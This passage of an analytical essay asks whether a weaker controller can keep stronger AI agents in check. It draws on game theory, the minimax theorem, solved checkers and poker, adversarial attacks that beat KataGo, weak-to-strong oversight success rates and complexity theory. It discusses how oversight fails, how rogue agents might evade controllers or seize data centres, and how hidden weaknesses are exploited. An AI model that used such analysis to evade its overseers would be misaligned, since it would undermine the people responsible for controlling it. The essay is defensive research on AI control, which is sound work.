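One reason for a flattening curve is that nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten imagines a player who makes a less than optimal move 1% of the time in games that last 50 moves. The player errs about once every two games, and so plays at least half of all games without a mistake. In those games, even a perfect opponent can do no better than break even on average. The player therefore scores at least 25% overall against a perfect opponent, and so can't be rated much more than 200 Elo points lower.

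This limits what a controller can achieve through better reasoning. If a competitor is already within 200 points of perfect play in some contest, no controller can score more than about 76% against it. No amount of computing power would give the controller the missing 1,800 points.

Felten thought chess programs were close to this ceiling, which he put at a rating of around 3600, based on research by Ken Regan. He expected progress to flatten within a few years. It has slowed but not stopped. According to the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish gained about 100 points in very slow games between July 2021 and January 2026, or about 22 a year, compared with the historical rate of 50 a year that Felten used. The Stockfish team reported a further gain of up to 44 points for version 19, released in 2026. Insiders can evidently misjudge how close their field is to perfection, and most fields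 are harder to judge than chess.

The gap between bad play and perfect play is smaller in a smaller game. In Jones's experiment, the gap between random and perfect play grew by about 500 Elo points each time the board gained a row and a column. A controller that can restrict a contest to a few simple options therefore reduces the largest possible lead for any competitor, including itself. Limiting its own lead matters less if the controller is the weaker side.

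Better software can also give a controller a lead. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess algorithm running on an ordinary computer from 1994 would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat him. Stockfish's developers estimated that version 14, from 2021, would need about 16 times as much thinking time to match version 17, from 2024, in games of a minute a side. A controller might gain as much from three years of software improvements as from a much larger data centre. But software is easier to steal than hardware. A lead in software disappears if a competitor gets a copy of the program, whereas a lead in hardware lasts until someone builds or captures more of it.

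Even that improvement didn't prevent every defeat. *Useful data* includes 35,840 pairs of games between the two versions, played from ordinary balanced openings with equal thinking time. Version 17 won 13,475 pairs, lost 131 and tied the rest. At that rate, it would have less than a 3% chance of playing 1,000 pairs without losing one.

### The limits of prediction

Board games may also exaggerate the value of reasoning, because most of the world is less predictable. A chess player can see the whole board, the rules never change, and chance plays no part. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* summarises an argument that extra intelligence is of limited use beyond some point, because examining the growing number of possible outcomes would take exponentially more resources. Errors also build up as a forecast reaches further into the future. Weather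 forecasters can measure only a small part of the atmosphere's state, so their models start out slightly wrong and get worse with every simulated day.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* illustrates this with a simple rule for a moving object: its position a second from now is the square of its present position, minus 1.9. The rule contains no randomness, but if someone measures the starting position with an error of one ten-billionth of a metre, their forecasts become useless after 49 seconds. A measurement a million times more accurate extends that to only 74 seconds.

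Better measurement helps more in some other systems, including the paper's own simulation of three bodies moving under gravity. But weather forecasting seems to have a firm limit. The paper cites research concluding that local forecasts won't reach beyond 15 or 16 days, no matter how much data or precision forecasters add. Forecasts within that limit can still improve, but this takes a lot of computing power. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times as much improved three-day forecasts by a third of a degree.

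Luck limits how often a better reasoner can win. Suppose luck alone settles 90% of contests, and the better reasoner always wins the other 10%. Even a flawless reasoner would then win only 55% of the time, a lead of 35 Elo points that more computing power could not increase.

These are the odds in the data-centre example, so the controller would still have a 99.996% chance of coming out ahead overall. But it could never meet the strict standard of losing no more than one encounter in 100,000, because that would require luck to settle no more than about one encounter in 50,000. When chance plays a large part, the controller can avoid a fatal loss only by avoiding the encounter or making the loss recoverable.

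The limits on prediction apply to competitors as well. A rogue AI whose plan depends on next month's weather, or on how a crowd of strangers will react to a rumour, can't predict the outcome much better than anyone else. This unpredictability gives a weaker controller some protection against long, elaborate plans, many of which will fail for reasons nobody foresaw. It gives less protection against a competitor that makes short plans and has many chances to try them.

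Researchers disagree about how much better than people an AI system could become within these limits. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes that future machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. Sotala accepts that the limits are real but sees no reason to think that people are close to them, and he expects that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. He seems right that the existence of a limit is little evidence of how close people are to it. Even a small improvement could have a large effect on a contest. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* itself points out that a trading program able to see five seconds further ahead than its rivals can dominate a market.

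Sotala's review of human expertise suggests another reason why better reasoning may help a controller less than it helps a chess player. In some professions, people with long experience do little better than novices. He reproduces a list that puts weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants among the professions with good performance, and intelligence analysts, parole officers and lie-detector judges among those with bad performance. He attributes the difference largely to feedback. A weather forecaster faces the same kind of task every day and learns the next morning whether the forecast was right, while a parole officer may wait years to learn how one decision turned out.

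Much of a controller's work would resemble a parole officer's. The controller would have to judge whether an agent that behaves well today will behave well next year, and it may never learn about some of its own mistakes. It could get more practice than any human officer by testing thousands of copies of an agent in simulations, but this would help only if agents behaved the same way outside them. It would have no real experience of fatal losses to learn from.

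### Weaker systems overseeing stronger ones

Engels and colleagues apply Elo ratings to scalable oversight, in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one. This task is closer to controlling AI agents. They give each model separate ratings for supervising and for evading supervision, and compare these with a measure of its general ability. In their account, general ability makes no difference until a model can do a task. After that, it helps steadily until the model does the task as well as possible. Two models with very different general abilities could therefore be equal at a simple task.

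When the supervised system was 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability, the estimated success rate of oversight ranged from 9.4% to 51.7% across four simulated tasks. The rate generally fell as the gap widened.

The highest figure comes from a task in which a judge chooses between the two sides of a debate, where tossing a coin would give 50%. So the results give little reason to expect a controller that is far behind to succeed. They are rough estimates, though, because the researchers instructed the models to act as adversaries in simplified games and measured general ability by Chatbot Arena, a ranking based largely on which chatbot answers people prefer. An overseer that does badly in these games might do better with tools, restrictions on the other system, or a task that favours it from the start.

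Engels and his co-authors also consider what happens when oversight repeats at regular intervals and any failure means permanent loss of control. The chance of still being in control then falls exponentially. If oversight fails 1% of the time and the risky step it covers takes place once a month, that chance halves every 69 months, a little under six years. If the step takes place only once a year, the chance halves every 69 years, even though the overseer reasons no better.

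## When can a fixed strategy hold against a smarter opponent?

A controller that reasons worse than its competitors might still be able to follow a fixed strategy that they can't exploit. Such strategies exist for a large class of games.

### The minimax theorem

In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, the result from which game theory grew. It covers two-player zero-sum games in which each player has a finite number of possible plans. A player can pick a single plan or choose among several at random, with any odds. If *x* stands for the controller's odds, *y* for the competitor's odds and *V*(*x*, *y*) for the controller's average result, the theorem is:

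max over *x* of [min over *y* of *V*(*x*, *y*)] = min over *y* of [max over *x* of *V*(*x*, *y*)]

On the left side of the equation, the controller chooses its odds first, and the competitor studies them and makes the most damaging reply. On the right side, the competitor has to choose first. Both sides equal the same number, which game theorists call the value of the game, so the controller does no worse by going first.

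A strategy's guaranteed value is the average result it secures whatever the opponent does. A controller can therefore publish the odds it will use to choose its moves years in advance and still get at least that value on average, even against an opponent who reasons a million times faster.

Suppose a guard protects two sites, with goods worth £3 million at one and £1 million at the other, but can be at only one site each night. A thief also goes to one site each night, and takes everything there if the guard is at the other.

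If the guard tries to guess where the thief will go, and the thief is better at guessing, the thief will go to the unguarded site every time and take at least £1 million a night. Always guarding the larger site is no better, because the thief then takes the £1 million from the smaller one.

Now suppose the guard chooses at random each night and goes to the larger site with probability *p*. In millions of pounds, the thief can expect 3 × (1 − *p*) from the larger site and 1 × *p* from the smaller. Both equal 0.75 when *p* is 0.75, so even if the thief learns the guard's odds, he can't average more than £0.75 million a night. He can also guarantee that average by going to the larger site on a random quarter of nights, so £0.75 million is the value of the game.

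The result of the guard's draw has to stay secret until the thief has chosen. If the thief could hack the random number generator, or watch the guard arrive, he could take at least £1 million a night again.

The guarantee also covers only the average loss. If the thief goes to the larger site every night, he succeeds one night in four, and the chance of ten nights without a theft there is less than 6%. A controller that can't tolerate a single loss has to divide its time differently. If losing the larger site did £1,000 million of damage, the guard's best plan would be to spend 1,000 nights in 1,001 there. To rule out that loss, the guard would have to stay there permanently and leave the smaller site unguarded.

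A fixed strategy can also fail to exploit an opponent's mistakes. If a foolish thief always went to the larger site, he would still succeed one night in four against a guard who follows fixed odds, whereas an observant guard would soon be waiting for him every time. But a clever thief might fake a habit to draw the observant guard to the wrong site, and that trick doesn't work against fixed odds.

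### Moves missing from the model

Suppose there is a third site, worth £2 million, that the guard doesn't know about. The thief takes £2 million from it every night without any risk. The guard's odds are still the best ones for a game with only the two known sites, but they don't protect the third.

If the guard had known about the third site, the best plan would have been to guard the £3 million site with probability 0.6 and the £2 million site with probability 0.4. The thief could then expect £1.2 million from either site (3 × 0.4 or 2 × 0.6). The guard could leave the smallest site unguarded, since it holds only £1 million.

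The guard's ignorance therefore costs £0.8 million a night. This is the old plan's exploitability in the three-site game, which is how much more than the value of the game an opponent gains by making the best possible reply. In the original game, its exploitability was zero.

The guard could also have left out other possibilities, such as an accomplice. If two thieves rob both of the original sites on the same night, the guard's odds lead to an average loss of £1.5 million. The minimax theorem is still true in all these cases, but the guard applied it to a game that didn't match the real one.

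A guard who notices the first theft can add the new site to the model and work out new odds, so the extra £0.8 million is lost only once. This takes some new reasoning, but much less than finding the site before the thief does. But a patient thief might leave the third site alone until it held something irreplaceable. To prevent that loss, the guard has to find the site first. A controller with a fixed strategy therefore still has to search for hidden flaws, as any other controller does.

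The controller can sometimes change the world to fit its model instead, just as the guard's employer could brick up all but two of the entrances. A fixed strategy is therefore most useful when combined with firm limits on what competitors can do.

### Games that computers have solved

For a few games that people play competitively, researchers have worked out a strategy with a guaranteed value close to the best possible. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) announced a strategy for checkers (draughts) that never loses with either colour. The strategy doesn't need randomness, because both players see the whole board and have nothing to guess.

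The team's computers worked backwards from the end of the game to find the correct result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion of them, and compressed the results into 237 gigabytes. They also searched forwards from the start, through about 10¹⁴ positions, until every line of play that mattered led to a known result. The project began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at its peak in 1992. It stopped in 1996 because the problem was still too hard, and restarted in 2001 with faster computers.

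Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, so the forward search covered only about one in five million of them. The search could skip most of the others because a player needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves.

Marion Tinsley, whom the paper calls the greatest checkers player ever, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Neither he nor any superintelligence could do better than a draw against the solved strategy. But if an opponent makes a losing mistake, the stored proof may not include a way to win, because the strategy is designed only to guarantee a draw.

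Poker is harder to solve because the players hide their cards. A player who bets only with good cards reveals that they are good, so a good strategy has to bluff at random. *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presented a nearly perfect strategy for a two-player version of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The game has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points.

Their program found the strategy by playing against itself. For each option at each decision, it kept a running total of how much better it would have done by always choosing that option, which game theorists call regret. It then chose options with more regret more often. Over time, each side could gain less and less by changing its strategy. The run used 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days, equivalent to about 900 years on a single core, and 10.9 terabytes of disk space.

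The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game (the big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes). Someone who played the best possible counter-strategy against it for 12 hours a day, at 200 games an hour, for 70 years would still have a 1 in 20 chance of being behind at the end.

Cepheus doesn't study its opponents, but it still beats people. In an extended version of the paper, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) report results from a website where anyone could play against it. They ranked the 821 usernames with at least 500 games by their results in half of their games, then measured their results in the other half so that lucky players wouldn't distort the comparison. The best fifth lost 87 thousandths of a big blind per game, and the worst fifth lost 225. Professionals commonly hope to win about 50 thousandths per game from a weaker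 opponent.

The guard at two sites gained nothing from a foolish thief, but Cepheus gains from foolish opponents without adjusting to them. In poker, many mistakes, such as folding a hand that is probably the best, cost a player money even if the opponent does nothing to exploit them. How much a fixed strategy wins from weaker opponents therefore depends on the game.

Most contests are far too large for computers to solve this way. Bowling and his co-authors mention game-theoretic systems for airport checkpoints, air marshals' schedules and coast guard patrols, which are closer to a controller's work than poker is. People have to decide what each system's model includes. Even the solution to poker covers only cards and bets, and Cepheus would have no defence against someone who hacked the server and read its hand.

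### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

The minimax theorem applies to opponents whose interests are completely opposed. In a general-sum game, a controller can still protect itself by assuming that its opponent only wants to hurt it, but it may give up a lot by doing so.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. The police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each gets two years in prison, and if both betray each other, each gets four. If only one betrays, he goes free and the other gets five years. A suspect who betrays never gets more than four years, which is the best limit he can guarantee himself. But if both suspects follow this cautious strategy, each gets twice as long as if both had stayed silent.

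When the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) introduced zero-determinant strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player using one remembers only the last round and cooperates with a fixed probability after each of that round's four possible outcomes. The right probabilities let the player force a fixed relationship between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does.

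In the version below, the extorter ensures that it saves three times as much prison time as the other player, compared with the four years each would get if both always betrayed. A negative saving means a sentence of more than four years.

| What happened in the last round | Extorter's saving (years) | Other player's saving (years) | Extorter's saving minus 3 × other's | Extorter's chance of silence next |
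|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both silent | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 |
| Only the other player betrayed | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 |
| Only the extorter betrayed | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both betrayed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To see why this works, we can count silence as 1 and betrayal as 0, then subtract the extorter's move this round from its chance of silence next round. After a round in which both were silent, the change is 22/26 − 1 = −4/26. After the other three outcomes, it is −13/26, 7/26 and 0. In each row, the change is the number in the fourth column divided by 26.

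Over a long game, these changes must average zero, because the extorter's share of silent rounds can't rise or fall forever. The fourth column must therefore average zero too, so the extorter's average saving is exactly three times the other player's. This holds however the other player behaves and however intelligent that player is.

According to The Aperiodical, a mathematics news site, the other player does best by staying silent every time, for an average sentence of about 3.1 years, while the extorter gets about 1.3. A player that keeps adjusting its behaviour to shorten its own sentence will end up doing this, and will get there sooner if it reasons better about that goal. This happens because each month it cuts from its own sentence also cuts three months from the extorter's.

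According to Press and Dyson, only an opponent with a theory of mind can do better, because it realises that its own behaviour can influence the extorter's choice of strategy. It can refuse to cooperate, accept four years for both of them, and wait for the extorter to offer better terms. The contest then becomes an Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a prize and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

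The extorter is guaranteed to do at least as well as the opponent, but both may do badly. If the opponent always betrays, neither player gains anything. A controller that uses extortion therefore depends on its opponent preferring a poor deal to no deal.

Researchers soon asked whether extorters would thrive in a population whose members copy successful strategies. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that they would instead evolve into less coercive players. As extorters become common, they meet each other more often, and two extorters soon fall into constant betrayal. The paper also found that extorters can survive and keep exploiting everyone else if they can recognise one another. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) also concluded that extortion can't be the end result of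 evolution, although it can help cooperation get started.

In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) identified a more successful group of zero-determinant strategies, called generous strategies, which forgive opponents who betray them. Except in the smallest populations, generous players resist replacement by others and can displace the uncooperative zero-determinant strategies. Stewart and Plotkin also re-ran a tournament of computer programs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod had organised decades earlier. Extortionate strategies won the most individual matches, but a generous strategy received the highest total payoff, according to the law article *Physics Breakthrough Disproves Fundamental Assumptions of the Chicago School* (2023).

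These objections are weaker for a single controller facing a single competitor, because the controller doesn't need anyone to copy its strategy. And people sometimes give in to extortion. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, volunteers played against computer programs. When the games were long and the volunteers knew they were facing a computer, the extortionate program scored more than the generous one. In more than half of its games, the extortionate program averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given it.

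### Committing first

Perhaps the volunteers behaved this way because they saw no point in holding out against a program that couldn't change its strategy. Game theorists call this advantage credible commitment. A player who visibly can't back down leaves the opponent to choose between giving way and a result that is bad for both.

Suppose two drivers meet at a single-lane bridge. Crossing first is worth 3 points to a driver, and crossing second is worth 1. If both wait, one eventually waves the other through, so each gets 2 points on average. If both drive on, they crash and each loses 6 points.

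If one driver's brakes have obviously failed, the other driver's best choice is to wait and take 1 point. Being a better driver or reasoner doesn't improve that choice. A weaker controller could use commitment in the same way, for example by setting up its data centres to shut down automatically when someone tampers with them. A competitor would then gain nothing by seizing them and couldn't talk anyone out of the shutdown.

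The competitor has to know about the commitment and believe it before choosing what to do. If the driver with failed brakes meets someone looking at a phone, they crash. A very intelligent competitor may be easier to deter than a careless one because it is more likely to work out that the threat is real, but it may also be better at finding a way to disable the threat.

The greater danger is that both sides commit. Suppose both drivers decide before they can see each other whether to drive straight onto the bridge. If each commits one time in eight, neither can gain by committing more or less often, since committing and waiting are both worth 1.875 points on average. Even so, they crash in one meeting out of 64, and their chance of getting through 100 meetings without a crash is about 21%.

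Higher stakes make sensible drivers more careful. If a crash costs 600 points instead of 6, each driver commits only once in 602 meetings, and they crash about once in 362,000. That rate would be low enough for many purposes, but it holds only if both drivers know the cost of a crash and calculate correctly. A driver who underestimates the cost will commit more often. A controller can also cause a disaster by itself if it commits to retaliation and then mistakes an equipment failure for an attack.

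Two extorters in the repeated prisoner's dilemma have the same problem in a milder form, and end up with four years each in every round. They can change their strategies after a few bad rounds, but drivers can't after a crash. A controller should therefore be much more willing to commit to threats it can withdraw after a misunderstanding than to ones it can't. It can also reduce the risk by announcing its commitments before competitors have made their own, and by asking for little enough that they would rather comply than fight.

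Committing to a randomized strategy in a zero-sum game carries no such danger. The guard can tell the thief about the 0.75 probability without losing anything or threatening to harm both of them.

### Strong programs with hidden weaknesses

A fixed strategy is safe to publish only if it has almost no exploitability, and good results against ordinary opponents don't prove that. Poker programs provide unusually clear evidence because researchers can calculate the exploitability of many of them exactly. Bowling and his co-authors compared several older programs' losses to Cepheus with their losses to the best possible opponent, both in thousandths of a big blind per game:

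| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to the best possible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 22.5 | 267 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37 |

Each figure for losses to Cepheus could be off by about 2.5 either way, so some of the small differences may be luck. Even so, a match against Cepheus would barely show that the 2009 version of Hyperborean was far more exploitable than the 2008 version. For comparison, a player who folded every hand immediately would lose 750. If people chose a controller by running a tournament, they could easily pick one with a serious weakness that no other entrant had tried to exploit.

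Go has the same problem at a level of play far above any human's. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it. With a rule against endless repetition, Go is a finite two-player zero-sum game, so the minimax theorem applies and an unexploitable strategy exists. Nobody can compute it, because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states.

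In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. To choose its moves, the adversary used KataGo's own neural network to predict the replies. Access to that network let it predict a stronger player's moves, which a weaker player normally can't do.

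The first adversary took 0.13% as much computing power to train as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that played without looking ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while stray enemy stones were still in KataGo's territory. Under the scoring rules in use, KataGo got no points for that territory.

The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing was safe, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the protected version, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. It found a different trick, which was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. A controller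 with a similar weakness might also get no useful warning.

This second adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of games in a smaller test of 50. A search that large takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

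The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it, yet it beats KataGo. KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, so the results form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo's huge lead over people therefore didn't predict how it would do against this opponent.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers began adding positions with these rings to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested the improved program and two other defences. One was to train an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The other was to replace KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the original design caused the weakness.

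All three defended programs lost to newly trained adversaries:

| Defence | New attack | Positions the program examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | A trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | A larger, longer ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
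| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring, found from an early starting point | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of neural network | A ring with several small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. When the nine-round program examined more positions in its last test against the long ring, the adversary's wins fell to 4%, and attacks on defended programs generally needed more computing power. But the adversary with the 81% win rate used less than 5% as much computation as the program it beat. People can learn to avoid the ring trick after a short explanation, whereas the programs kept failing when the ring's shape changed slightly.

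Tseng and colleagues suspect that the usual training method causes the weakness. A program that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side learns to exploit them. They suggest training against more varied opponents, or using methods like the one that produced Cepheus, which are designed to approach an unexploitable strategy. Such methods have worked for poker and the board game Stratego, but nobody has yet shown that they would fix KataGo.

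Another suggestion is to let the defending program keep learning during the contest. In the attacks, the adversary practised against a frozen copy of its opponent, and a controller could make practice harder by keeping its strategy secret and changing it often. But secrecy gives only partial protection, because an adversary can sometimes beat a program it has never practised against. The one trained to beat KataGo also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Even these low win rates are surprising, because the adversary loses to amateurs.

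### A weaker player with the right plan

The attacks on KataGo should encourage a controller that is weaker than its opponents, though they are a warning to one that is stronger. An expert Go player who co-wrote the 2022 paper studied the adversary's games and learned the ring trick well enough to use it without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

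Wang and colleagues used about 2,200 days of graphics-processor time, spread over many machines, to find the plan, but a person could then learn it from a collection of games. A controller could likewise spend months looking for weaknesses in a copy of a dangerous agent, then give the resulting plan to a much simpler system to carry out when necessary.

For this to work, the controller needs a copy of the agent to practise against, or of something similar enough to have the same weaknesses. Laboratories have copies of the systems they build, so they are much better placed than someone facing an unknown agent. The strategy also has to work in the real contest, where the agent might behave differently than it did in practice.

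A plan like this may not stay useful for long. KataGo's extra training almost eliminated the original adversary's wins, and Tseng and his co-authors found that defending against a known attack takes much less computing power than finding one. In their nine rounds of training, the attacking side used 18 times as much as the defending side. A competitor that survives the first use of a controller's best plan, or hears about it from another agent, can train against it. The controller therefore has good reason to save such a plan for an emergency and to keep looking for new ones.

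## What does computational complexity say about the gap that matters?

It takes computing power to search for an unexploitable strategy or for the weak spot in an opponent's strategy. Computational complexity theory studies how quickly such work grows as problems get bigger. The limits it establishes apply to both people and machines, so they might stop any competitor from getting far ahead of a controller.

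### How the work grows

Suppose a clerk has a pile of bills. Adding up 200 bills takes twice as long as adding up 100. Comparing each bill with every other one takes about four times as long for 200 bills as for 100, because the work grows with the square of the number of bills. If the clerk checks whether some of the bills add up to exactly £1,000 by trying every combination, each extra bill doubles the work.

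Faster computers help much less with that last problem. If an old computer could just manage 100 items in a day, one a million times as fast could manage the following:

| How the work grows | Items the faster computer can handle in a day |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of items | 100 million |
| With the square of the number | 100,000 |
| With the cube of the number | 10,000 |
| Doubling with each extra item | 120 |

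In complexity theory, the class P contains problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. NP contains problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The £1,000 problem is in NP because anyone can add up a proposed set of bills, even if that set was hard to find. Most experts believe that some problems in NP are outside P, but nobody has proved it.

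The larger class EXPTIME allows the work to grow exponentially, and its hardest problems are definitely outside P. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that these problems include perfect play in chess on boards of any size. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983 and for checkers in 1984.

These theorems describe how the difficulty of perfect play grows with the size of the board. They don't rule out solving a board of one particular size, as a team did for ordinary checkers. But no method can find perfect play efficiently on boards of every size, so in a large enough game the controller and the competitor both have to approximate.

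In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian write that a program designed to find the perfect chess move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They argue that engineers should look for the program that does best on the computer it has to run on, a standard they call bounded optimality. Two agents can both fall far short of perfection and still differ greatly by this standard. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson on the same point. He writes that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, as long as they had better rules of thumb than people have.

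### Does complexity keep every lead small?

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam uses computational complexity to argue that an AI could not improve itself into a runaway lead. His main example is chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, yet exact chemical calculations are still impractical for more than a few electrons. Even with the fastest approximate methods, the work grows with the square of the problem's size.

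Naam then supposes that designing intelligence is equally hard, so the work needed grows with the square of the intelligence. If a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as itself, the AI can do twice as much design work as the team did. Twice the work produces a successor only √2 (about 1.41) times as intelligent as the AI, a gain of about 40%. That successor can do 1.41 times as much work as its designer, so its own successor gains only 19%. The gains keep shrinking, and intelligence levels off at twice that of the first AI.

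He also points to Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. These help design the next generation, but the time between doublings has stayed roughly constant. In his posts for Princeton CITP, Felten similarly found it very plausible that designing machines has the same diminishing returns as chess, in which case an AI that designed its own successors would improve only slightly faster than linearly.

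Gwern's essay restates the general argument as a chain of premises, the first five of which are:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in difficult complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the problems are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the rest.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
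5. Slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences.

Gwern disputes the first premise, arguing that the theorems are mostly about exact answers in the worst case, whereas an agent usually needs a good answer in a typical case. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, is at least as hard as anything in NP. Yet people have found the exact answer for 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. This weakens the second premise too, since a problem with 85,900 cities is not small. An agent can also change the problem, as when a warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way follows lines painted on the floor.

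The third premise leaves out constant factors. Complexity classes describe how the work grows as the problem gets larger, not how long it takes, so two programs in the same class can differ in speed by a factor of thousands. An agent can also use more hardware. Naam's calculation keeps the hardware fixed, but if his AI could use ten times as much and did ten times as much design work with it, its intelligence would level off ten times as high.

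How much this helps depends on the problem. If each added item doubles a problem's difficulty, a millionfold advantage lets an agent handle only 20 more items, so Naam is right that the best agent won't be far ahead on such problems. But the same advantage lets an agent handle a version of his own chemistry problem that is 1,000 times larger.

Gwern's reply to the fourth premise matters most for a controller: the reward in a competition depends on being ahead, not on how far ahead. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. A delivery company that removes the last 1–2% of waste from its routes gains a major advantage, because its profit margin is only a few per cent. The fifth premise ignores compounding, which the data-centre example illustrated.

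Naam's argument is about how fast an AI can improve itself, and on that question it has some force. If he is right, a controller is less likely to face a competitor that overtakes it in an afternoon. But even if improvement is slow, one agent could still be well ahead of another, and a small lead could still be decisive. The writer William Hertling doubted that anyone could settle even the question of speed. In *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), he compares it to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, which multiplies several probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

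The question is still open. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, considers both self-improvement that explodes and self-improvement that soon fizzles out. It also warns that self-improvement could produce larger jumps in capability from one model to the next. A controller with a comfortable margin over this year's agents could then lose that margin when a single new model is released.

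### When an opponent chooses the problem

The reply about typical cases is weaker in a contested environment, because a competitor can search for the worst case and give it to the controller. Gwern's essay mentions the example of quicksort, a popular method for putting a list in order. Quicksort picks one item, divides the others into those that come before it and those that come after, and then does the same with each part. For a list of a million items, it typically needs about 28 million comparisons. But if every item it picks happens to be the first or last of those remaining, it needs about 500 billion, or 18,000 times as many. An attacker who knows how a website's sorting program picks items can send it such a list and bring the site to a halt.

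The adversaries that beat KataGo did something similar, by steering it into positions that rarely arise in ordinary games.

The simple remedy for quicksort is to pick the items at random. Then no list makes it slow on average, even if the attacker knows the program perfectly. The computer scientist Andrew Yao analysed this kind of contest as a zero-sum game in which one player chooses a program and the other chooses the problem it has to solve. By the minimax theorem, the first player can choose a random mixture of programs that holds up against any problem. But the best mixture may contain too many programs for any computer to store.

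### A short list of plans is nearly enough

A much shorter mixture does almost as well, as Lipton and Young (1994), in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved for every finite two-player zero-sum game. Suppose the competitor has *N* possible plans. The controller can make a list of *k* plans and choose one at random each time, with equal odds. Some list guarantees a result within ε of the value of the game, where ε is a fraction of the difference between the best and worst possible results, provided that:

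*k* ≥ ln *N* / (2ε²)

If the competitor has 2¹⁰⁰ plans, or about 10³⁰, and ε is 0.05, the controller needs about 14,000 plans. A phone could store them.

To prove this, suppose we draw the *k* plans at random from the best possible mixture. Against any one of the competitor's plans, their average result will probably be close to the value of the game. The chance that it is worse than that value by more than ε is at most e^(−2*k*ε²), which shrinks exponentially as *k* grows. Once this chance is below 1/*N*, the expected number of the competitor's *N* plans that beat the list by more than ε is less than one, so some draws must produce a list that none of those plans can beat by that much.

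The competitor gains surprisingly little from having more plans. Going from 2¹⁰⁰ plans to 2²⁰⁰ would square the number of plans but only double the controller's list, to about 28,000. This is encouraging for a weaker controller in a complicated world, as long as the model of the game includes all those plans.

Making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many plans. The error is also measured as a fraction of the whole range of results, which is a serious problem if one of those results is a catastrophe. In the version of the guard's game where losing the larger site does £1,000 million of damage, the best strategy limits the average loss to about £1 million a night. An error of 5% of the range could add £50 million to that. Against a competitor with 2¹⁰⁰ plans, reducing the error to £1 million could take a list of about 35 million plans. A short list is therefore more useful for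 coming out ahead overall than for avoiding a single fatal loss.

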